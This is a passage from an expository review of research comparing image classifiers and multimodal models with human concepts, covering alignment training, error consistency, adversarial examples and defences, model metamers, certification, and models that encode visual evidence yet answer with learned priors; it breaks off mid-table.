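Ordinary training on labels penalises a network by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct category. If a network gives a photograph of a lizard 90% "lizard" and 10% "salamander", the penalty is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The penalty is the same if the 10% goes to "broccoli" instead. This training therefore never directly rewards a network for putting lizards nearer to salamanders than to broccoli. It does reward separating lizards from everything else, which is almost exactly what a class-boundary triplet tests.

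The results for the three supervised transformers fit this explanation. ViT-L, the largest, had the highest original score at class boundaries and the lowest on coarse triplets. Its extra capacity may have helped separate the categories without arranging them sensibly relative to one another.

DINOv1 has the same architecture as ViT-B but learned from ImageNet's photographs without the labels. It scored 52.4% on coarse triplets against ViT-B's 36.1%, so the photographs are not the main problem. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels scored 46.5%, ten points above ViT-B.

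### Missing from the encoder, or given too little weight?

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried two partial versions of the method, which help locate the fault. In one, they fitted only a linear map to each network's frozen encoder, as they had for the teacher. In the other, they fine-tuned the whole network, but used a teacher that had not been adjusted to human choices. The table gives scores on coarse triplets.

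| Network | Original | Linear map only | Fine-tuned, unadjusted teacher | Fine-tuned on AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B | 46.9 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 |

For SigLIP and CapPa, the linear map did about as well as retraining the whole network. Their encoders already contained the information about how categories are related, but it had too little effect on the measured similarity between two images. ViT-B gained only five points from the map but 32 from full retraining, so its encoder had either lost much of this information or stored it in a form that a linear map can't extract. A map fitted to more than 1,854 pictures might have recovered more.

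The team then measured how distances between images had changed in each layer of ViT-B. Images from the same broad group, such as animals, had moved closer together relative to the rest, and images from different groups had moved apart. This generally held in every layer, and the changes grew towards the output. AligNet training acts directly only on the final representation, so the late layers should change most regardless of where the fault began.

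### Whether mistakes follow the similarities

If ViT-B represents lizards similarly to plants, we might expect it to mistake lizards for plants too. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) tested whether networks generally confuse categories they represent similarly, using eight networks they trained on 100 ImageNet categories. They treated the readout's weights for a category as the network's template for it, and measured how similar each pair of templates was. They also counted how often each network confused the two categories on test images. They kept only the strongest links between categories from each set of measurements, then calculated what share of the links in one set also appeared in the other.

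Filus and colleagues took each pair of categories linked by their templates and found the pair's most specific shared ancestor in WordNet. In this hierarchy, "object" is at level 3 and "animal" is at level 7. The average level of the shared ancestor was roughly 7 to 8 for the networks and 8 to 9 for links taken from WordNet itself. Networks with deeper links also tended to have more confusions that their templates could explain.

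Some of this agreement is automatic, because the readout computes its answers from those same weights. If "lion" and "arctic fox" have similar weights, an image that scores high for one tends to score high for the other. The strange links are more informative. One network linked "coral reef" with the rock beauty, a fish that people photograph on reefs. Another linked "robin" with "stage", perhaps because both often appear against the sky and some instruments look like branches. Filus and colleagues based these explanations on a few training images and did not test them by changing the background.

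They conclude that networks learn quite specific hierarchies, which seems to contradict the near-chance coarse scores on Levels. But they kept only the strongest links, which mostly join close relatives. A network can represent foxes as similar to wolves without consistently representing lizards as closer to dogs than to ferns.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

A network's mistakes can follow its own similarities and still differ from a person's. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images. It is usually written κ:

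κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share that their accuracies p₁ and p₂ would produce by chance, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means agreement on every image.

In one of their tests, which used 160 black silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and CNNs 54%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If a person and a CNN with these accuracies agreed on 100 of the 160 images, observed agreement would be 0.625 and κ would be (0.625 − 0.52)/0.48, or about 0.22.

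Some images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and only the shape counted as correct. On these images, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, made errors much more like ResNet-50's (κ = 0.711) than like people's (κ = 0.066).

Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. In the silhouette example, even if the person got right every image the CNN did, the two would agree on only 79% of images, giving a κ of 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low 2020 scores to this limit. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) recalculated later results with margins of error. The gap between people and networks remained, but many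 of the differences between networks could be due to chance.

Later networks do score higher. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports κ values of 0.43 between people, 0.26 for ViT-22B and 0.28 for a large OpenCLIP model on a broader set of 17 tests. Blurring the test images raised OpenCLIP's κ to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. The people had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, and Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur roughly matches what the eye passes on in that time. Blurring did not change the network's weights, so a large part of the gap in κ evidently reflects what people could see and reveals little about their concepts.

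Results for multimodal models are mixed. On questions about pictures, *HumanVQA* (2026) reports a κ of about 0.4 between the best models and the human consensus, compared with 0.51 to 0.63 between one participant and the rest when people had longer to look. In a test of how people group visual elements, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its errors had a correlation of only 0.53 with the items people found hard, compared with 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

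Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a network calls it a clock, the measure counts them as agreeing, although only the network has made a gross category error. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked at the wrong answers given for distorted photographs from 16 categories and measured how lopsided the confusions were. If a network calls 20% of bears "dog" but only 6% of dogs "bear", the difference for that pair is 0.14.

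| | Share of category pairs with any difference | Average difference in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| Networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |

People's confusions lean slightly one way across many pairs, while a network gives the same few answers for many images of different things. The second column, the average difference, is better evidence than the first, which counts any difference, however small, and so rises with the number of trials. The human figure in the first column also pools several people, whereas the average difference was low for every individual tested. Newer networks, including CLIP, still had the lopsided pattern even though they were among the best on error consistency. Two kinds of training on distorted images brought the average difference below the human level, to 0.030 and 0.025. They also spread the confusions over somewhat more pairs than in ordinary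 CNNs, but the share of pairs with any difference was still only 0.503 and 0.583.

### Imitating judgments and having a concept

Andrew Lampinen, one of the AligNet researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) that the method teaches models about "the hierarchical structure of human conceptual knowledge". But it may teach them only to reproduce people's choices. A rubber lizard resembles a real one in most respects but is not an animal, and odd-one-out choices may never reveal that difference.

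People's choices also change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several AligNet researchers, describes a triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When people also saw a picture of a deer, they picked the canoe as the odd one out, leaving the two pictures with animals. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog, leaving the two vehicles. Letting the extra picture change the weight of each feature improved predictions by up to 15%, and also helped networks already trained on AligNet. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collects a separate odd-one-out choice for each aspect in which pictures can be alike. AligNet gives a network one fixed arrangement of the categories, whereas a person can switch between several.

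The main evidence on the other side is that AligNet improved performance on tasks it wasn't designed for. In each test, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new linear readout. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On BREEDS, where the readout might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles, every network improved on all four sets. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers misclassify them, the average gain was 5.6 points and the largest was 9.5. There is no obvious reason why memorising people's answers to similarity questions would produce these gains.

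But the human choices may account for only a small part of the gains. Most of the gain from one-example learning remained when the team used the unadjusted teacher, so that part came from copying SigLIP. Adding the human choices improved 80 of 110 further comparisons, usually by a little. They may have contributed more on BREEDS, because the large SigLIP model that had served as the teacher also improved when the team fine-tuned it on AligNet. That model already had the original representations, so there was little else for it to learn besides the human adjustment, though the extra training on clusters could also have helped.

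The human choices clearly changed which features mattered. Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of ViT-B on AligNet and another with the unadjusted teacher, then picked 200 pairs of same-category images on which the two copies disagreed most. The second copy seemed to separate images by surface features, such as whether a photograph of a golf cart was in colour or black and white. When 49 people rated how similar the two images in each pair were in content, their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet copy's similarities and at −0.12 with the other copy's. Choosing the most extreme disagreements exaggerates the contrast, but the result suggests that human choices can make a network rely less on surface cues.

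Higher accuracy on these tests doesn't show which mistakes disappeared, so it is still unclear whether the models label fewer lizards as plants. AligNet's benefit also shrinks for stronger models. With it, SigLIP got slightly worse on artistic renditions and on images with added noise or blur. SigLIP 2 still improved in most of the one-example and BREEDS tests, but its results on the ImageNet variants, including ImageNet-A, stayed almost the same or got somewhat worse.

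## Small pixel changes that alter the answer

Anyone can see that the "iPod" note on the apple misled CLIP, but other mistakes have no visible cause. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that the old and new versions look the same. AlexNet labelled the new versions "ostrich", whatever they showed.

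Szegedy and colleagues called such images adversarial examples. To make one, they picked a wrong category and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose it. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, in all the networks they studied.

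The direction of the change matters far more than its size. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Changes designed for one network can also cause errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digits, designed changes for the first, and then enlarged them. The second network misclassified 43% of the images altered this way, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

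### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a plain weighted sum has this weakness. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, and the weights have an average size of m, ignoring their signs. An attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers every number that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes push the score the same way, so it rises by

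ε × m × n

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 numbers. If ε is 1/255, a single brightness step, and m is 0.01, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In the earlier softmax example, "cow" beat "horse" by 2 points. If the weighted sum were the difference between those two scores, changing each number by one invisible step would be more than enough to reverse the answer. If the attacker moved each number up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical effect would be about 0.015, or 388 times smaller.

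Over a very small range, a deep network often behaves like a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising each number in an image would increase or reduce the network's error, then changed every number by the same small amount in the direction that would increase it. In their best-known example, this made the network GoogLeNet label a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

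Each layer can also enlarge a change that it receives. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this enlargement for each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights. The limit was 2.75 times for the first layer and between 3 and 11 times for each of the others. Multiplied together, the eight limits come to nearly 800,000 times. Changes to real images may be enlarged far less than this worst case, but the limits mean that the instability could start as early as the first layer.

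### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suspected that the patterns help it classify ordinary photographs. They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from an image x, scaled so that its average is zero. For a question with two answers, let y be +1 for one category and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if

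the average of y × f(x) is above zero,

and robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to each image. How furry an image looks would probably be robust. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels could be useful without being robust.

To test whether such fragile features are enough to learn from, they chose a new category for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave that category as its answer, and changed the label to match. A picture labelled "deer" might still look exactly like a cat, so nearly the whole training set seemed mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

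In one version they chose the new category at random, so the visible object had almost no connection with the label. In the other they always moved to the next category on the list, so they labelled every cat "deer". A network that learned from the visible objects in the second version would get every ordinary photograph wrong.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
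|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new category always the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten equally common categories, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet sorts 203 ImageNet categories into nine groups, and its figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 categories are dogs.

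The 43.7% is the most striking result because every training image contained a visible cue that consistently matched its label but led to the wrong answer in the test. The network still did well because the faint patterns that make a network answer "deer" also occur in ordinary photographs of deer. These patterns help predict the label, which is the only standard training applies. Like the grass in photographs of cows, they are surface cues, but people can't see them and so can't crop them out or list them as possible causes of error.

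The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned some of the same patterns. The architectures that learned most from the altered images were also most easily fooled by examples made for a different network.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not transfer between networks and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. The fragile features may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

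### Real patterns or artefacts

A pattern in a photograph can be useful for prediction even if it isn't part of the object photographed. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate had considered only random noise and real signal, and had overlooked artefacts, which the processing itself creates. For example, a lens flare is a good guide to a light source's position and brightness, but there is no flare in the scene. Similarly, when engineers add smooth waves together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

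Buckner leaves open whether the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found are artefacts. Some animals have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in bird plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Buckner suggests tracing which design choices in a network produce which patterns, and checking whether very different methods find the same ones. A further test is whether acting on a pattern gives any control over the thing itself.

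The evidence on the second point is mixed. Networks with different architectures learned from the same altered images, but all of them were neural networks with similar training, so the result could come from an artefact they share.

Whether the fine patterns a classifier detects are real matters little to whether it understands concepts. Suppose deer have a pattern in their coats that cameras record and eyes miss. An animal without that pattern could still be a deer, and a cat with a trace of it would still be a cat.

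### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Adversarial examples seem less strange if people can guess how a network labelled them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments. The first used 48 artificial patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it labelled "bagel". People guessed which of two labels was AlexNet's and were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. When they chose from all 48 labels, they still picked AlexNet's more often than chance for 79% of the patterns. People also did better than chance on most of a set of three-dimensional objects with misleading surfaces, such as an orange that a network labelled a power drill.

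Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks lack the distinction people make between looking like something and being it. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A network limited to a fixed list of labels can't express that distinction, so it may just be choosing the nearest label, as the participants were.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives good reasons to doubt that people and classifiers interpret adversarial images similarly. Agreement between them varied greatly across people and images, and much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. It fell to nearly chance when the researchers controlled which images and alternative labels people saw.

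The finding concerns patterns that people can see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they add that this may be due to the limits of human eyes and computer screens rather than to human concepts. That is a fair point about comparing people with machines, but it doesn't make "gibbon" a better answer. A system that detects finer detail than people can should still recognize that a faint speckle over a panda doesn't turn it into another animal.

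### Training on the attacks

The usual defense is adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the changed image with its correct label. The program repeats the search at every training step, because the most damaging change depends on the network's current weights.

Training on random noise protects a network against adversarial examples much less than training on adversarial examples does. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiments on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. After training with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, it still misclassified between 86% and 90%.

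Ilyas and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show both the benefit and the drawback. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image.

| Training | Ordinary images | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on rebuilt images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

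For the last row, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that the adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images, without any attacks, produced a network with considerable resistance. Much of the weakness therefore comes from what the training images contain. This also helps explain the 4.4-point loss in the second row, since a network that stops using fragile features loses some evidence that predicts the label.

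The loss of accuracy is often larger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attacks. The ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ordinary images than the same architectures with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, under RobustBench's main type of attack, the average loss was 7.6 points, though Bunzel had to compare many of those models with a related architecture.

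RobustBench reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under a standard set of four strong attacks. In Bunzel's July 2026 analysis, the leading CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% when the attacks could change each color value in a pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, and 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images. The leading ImageNet model scored 62.12% with changes of up to 4/255, which people would barely notice, and 78.80% on ordinary images. The newest entries in the ranking, including both of these models, date from 2024, so better results from 2025 or 2026 may exist elsewhere.

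### Different images, same representation

In an adversarial example, the network reacts to a change that people ignore. A network can also fail to respond to a change that people find enormous. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for this second fault at each stage of a network (a layer or block of layers) in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

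Researchers recorded a photograph's representation at one stage of a network. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same representation at that stage, creating what they call a model metamer. Later stages work only from that representation, so their output is nearly the same for both images, and the network gives the metamer and the photograph the same label.

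People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers made from early stages tend to look much like the original photograph. But in all ten standard image networks, people's accuracy fell at later stages and was near chance by the latest ones, where many metamers look like plain noise. The layers evidently discard nuisance variation, as in Buckner's account of abstraction, but also much of what a person needs to see an animal in the picture.

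Networks trained without labels showed the same decline, so labels are not the cause. Texture bias doesn't explain it either, because networks trained on stylised images had metamers that were just as hard to recognise.

Adversarial training made metamers from the late stages easier for people to recognise, though still harder than ordinary photographs. Training with random noise did not have this effect. Adversarial training also had a modest effect at best on the configural shape score. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so vulnerability to attacks and unrecognisable metamers are at least partly separate faults.

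Metamers show that an image can produce a late representation that the readout labels "cow" without containing anything that looks like a cow. They don't show that a network will misclassify photographs, because they are very unlike anything a camera produces. Much of this effect is specific to each network. When other networks failed to recognise a metamer, people usually failed too.

### Proving that the answer won't change

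A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certification instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Randomized smoothing is the certification method that works most readily for large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result for it in 2019.

The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary network classifies all the copies, and the smoothed classifier gives the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability that the network gives this answer to a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

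R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one, so the share of copies labelled "cow" can't fall very far, whatever the network's weights are. The proof relies on p₁ and p₂, which in practice are estimated from a large sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

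A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. Moving each of its 150,528 numbers by one brightness step makes a change of length 388/255, or about 1.5, so the certificate doesn't cover the attack in the weighted-sum example. More noise would give a larger radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also hides more of the picture, which usually lowers the probability of the top answer.

The radius also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A program that outputs "cow" for every image has a p₁ of 1 and an unlimited radius. Suppose a classifier that relies on the ground in the picture is given a photo of a cow on a beach, and it labels 90% of the noisy copies "horse" and 10% "cow". The certificate then guarantees that no change shorter than 0.64 will correct the mistake.

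Most changes that test for a concept are far larger than the certified radius. If grass fills half of a photograph and someone replaces it with sand, altering each color value there by 0.3, the change has a length of about 82, more than a hundred times that radius. Putting a paper note on an apple or elephant skin on a cat would also be a change far outside it.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classifiers beyond such small distances. Their classifiers had adversarial training rather than certificates, but both methods control the answer only close to given images. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels. A person's choice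 matched the majority of the other viewers about 86% of the time, while the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

Those last figures look worse than they are, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person, so the average across the four had to be about 50%. But a classifier that drew the line between categories where people do would have scored around 86%, and none of the four did.

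Seventeen other robust classifiers, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between people. The classifiers that resisted attacks best were not reliably closer to people than the rest.

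## Multimodal models that encode the right answer but give a wrong one

Multimodal language models now seldom fail on ordinary photographs as badly as a robust classifier that labels a lion "race car", but they make a different mistake with animals they do recognise. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five leading models pictures of mammals with five legs and birds with three, and asked how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the usual number of legs for that kind of animal.

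In earlier cases, a classifier got the category wrong because it relied on texture or background grass. Here the model gets the category right but answers with what is normally true of that category, even when the picture shows something different. A person who has the concept of a dog also expects four legs, but can still count five when a picture shows five. People did this almost perfectly after looking at the pictures for two seconds.

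The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They used an image generator to draw 91 animals from the side and add a leg to each, and threw out unclear images. They also altered other familiar things and built grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern.

| Altered picture | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Animal with an extra leg | 2.1% |
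| Game board with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Car or shoe logo with a changed element | 6.1% |
| Flag with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Grid with one odd cell | 22.4% |
| Chess or xiangqi starting position with one piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |

On a sample of unaltered pictures, all five models answered every question correctly, so they knew the usual numbers.

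The grids are the most surprising case because Vo, Dang and colleagues invented them, so no model could have memorised their contents. Yet 56% of the wrong answers matched what one would predict from the neighbouring cells. Part of the error must therefore come from the rest of the picture, without any stored fact about the subject being involved. Removing the surroundings raised average accuracy across all the tasks, including optical illusions, from 17% to 38%. Telling the models to rely only on the image raised it by less than two points.

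### Altered pictures in 2026

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested sixteen newer models on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows the same subject with an unusual number, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models chose from four answers. They averaged 91.6% correct on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, they gave the usual number. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

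Anthropic's Sonnet 5, introduced in June 2026, scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 with 64.6% and Qwen3.8 with 62.1%. The rise from 2% on animal legs to about 50% on this later test is weak evidence of progress, because the later test offers a list of answers and includes larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the main test, and switching it on for four open models raised accuracy by 3.8 points. They did not test the strongest systems released since the summer, which may do better.

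The models wrongly gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64 to 67% of pictures) than when one was added (22 to 36%).

The mistake also occurs outside counting, but it varies by subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on counting questions fell from 93.2% on original pictures to 15.1% on altered ones. On questions about whether something is present, it fell from 97.1% to 57.7%, but on industrial pictures it rose from 72.6% to 85.1%.

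### The leg count survives the image encoder

When a model says that a five-legged animal has four legs, its image encoder may have lost the fifth leg, or its language model may have failed to use that information. Vo, Dang and colleagues trained linear probes to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals at several stages of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They did the same with plain drawings of four or five rectangles. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

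| Stage | Legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion to the language model's format | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected. The figures fit that, but the five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of image editing, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of the leg. The rectangles don't have this problem, but the model answered poorly there too, even though nobody has strong expectations about how many rectangles a drawing contains. This model's language part has only half a billion weights and may simply count badly.

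Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, because they compare a model's failures with its own successes. They tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion weights on objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. For each object, they measured the distance between the model's representations of the wrongly coloured version and the normal one. In most models, this distance was about the same whether the model went on to favour the colour shown or the usual colour. Probes on early layers could also read the colour nearly as well in the failures as in the successes. The failures and successes differed in the gap between the last layer's scores for the two colour words.

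### How many errors are of this kind?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated the share for ordinary photographs, using questions such as "What is the color of the car?" They read the representations at the patches covering the car and checked, layer by layer, whether the correct answer, "yellow", ranked above other colour words. They then used a small classifier to determine whether the evidence was present. In this type of language model, the patches come before the question and can't take information from it, so any evidence found there came from the picture.

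By this measure, the right answer was available in 84.4% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL.

Because the probe can itself be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower limit:

share of errors with the evidence present ≥ 1 − (misses on the errors) / (misses on the same images with the object obscured)

Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 16% of the errors, and that this share rises to 70% when the object is blurred. If the probe finds none at least as often when the evidence is absent as when the object is blurred, it will find none in at least 70% of the errors that lack evidence. Those errors can therefore be at most 16/70, or 23%, of the total, so the evidence is present in at least 77%. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

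The limits depend on that assumption about blurring. The probe also has an easier task than the model, since the researchers give it the car's location and the answer to check, so some of the errors they count as unused evidence may be failures to find the right object. Still, increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had detected evidence as where it hadn't, which suggests that the probe measures something relevant.

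### The right answer in the middle layers

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, looked for the right answer inside the language model itself. Three open models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" When the object was absent, it was one that often appears alongside the things in the picture, which makes a wrong "yes" more likely. Zhang took the first 200 errors from each model.

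The last step of a language model turns its representation of the text so far into a score for every possible next word. Zhang applied that step to the middle layers, a technique called the logit lens. An error counted as "encoded" if the right answer scored highest in at least one of those layers. Zhang then used activation patching to test whether the middle layers affected the final answer, copying activations from questions the model had answered correctly into ones it had got wrong.

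| Model | Layers in the language model | Strongest signal | Errors with the right answer in a middle layer | Answers corrected by a transplant, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | Layers 12–13 | 74.5% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28 | Layers 10–17 | 91.0% | 0 of 44 |
| InternVL3 | 28 | Layers 18–21 | 68.5% | 1 of 50 |

Zhang concludes that the models encode answers they do not give and that this encoding does not drive the final answer, but both claims are doubtful.

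The middle layers almost always ranked "yes" first when the model wrongly answered "no", but they ranked "no" first in fewer than 5% of cases when it wrongly answered "yes". The same result would appear if the middle layers favoured "yes" for every picture. LLaVA's numbers closely match this explanation, since 148 of its 200 errors (74%) were wrong "no" answers. Ruling it out would require checking how often the middle layers rank "yes" first when the model correctly answers "no".

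The transplants were also unlikely to correct wrong answers. Zhang used only donor questions whose right answer was the opposite of the tested question's right answer, so that a correction couldn't come from simply copying the donor's answer. But there were only two possible answers, so if a model had wrongly said "no", the transplant came from a question where "no" was correct, and there is little reason why that should change the answer to "yes".

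Each transplant also replaced the representation at only one position in the sequence of image patches and words. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that this has almost no effect even when the copied representation comes from a run that favours a different answer. Copying the representation at the last position from the run for a yellow banana into the run for a blue one changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0 to 1% of cases. Copying all the image positions changed it in 51 to 84% of cases, and copying the text positions changed it in at most 2%. Evidently, the colour is still spread over the image patches at those layers, and later layers collect it from there.

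One of Zhang's transplants did work. Replacing the output of a single attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3 corrected 13 of 50 answers in one sample and 16 of 50 in a second. Using random numbers of the same size instead corrected 7 of 50, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the computation. The head's role is unclear, because it gave 96% of its attention to its own position and its output did not represent "yes" or "no".

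Zhang also added the middle layer's scores to LLaVA's final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers but none of 51 wrong "yes" answers, as one would expect if adding these scores mostly shifts answers toward "yes". Zhang does not claim that the method improves overall accuracy.

### Failing to see and failing to know

Some wrong answers about a picture concern facts that aren't visible in it. One model was asked where the insect in a photograph is native to, and it answered the East Coast of North America. The insect was a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted such errors in two steps. They first asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, and asked the same about three other species. A model that said yes to the right name and no to the rest had recognised the subject.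 They then repeated the original question with the moth's name in it.

They ran this on four open models with nearly 7,000 questions. The table gives the lowest and highest share among the models.

| Result | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
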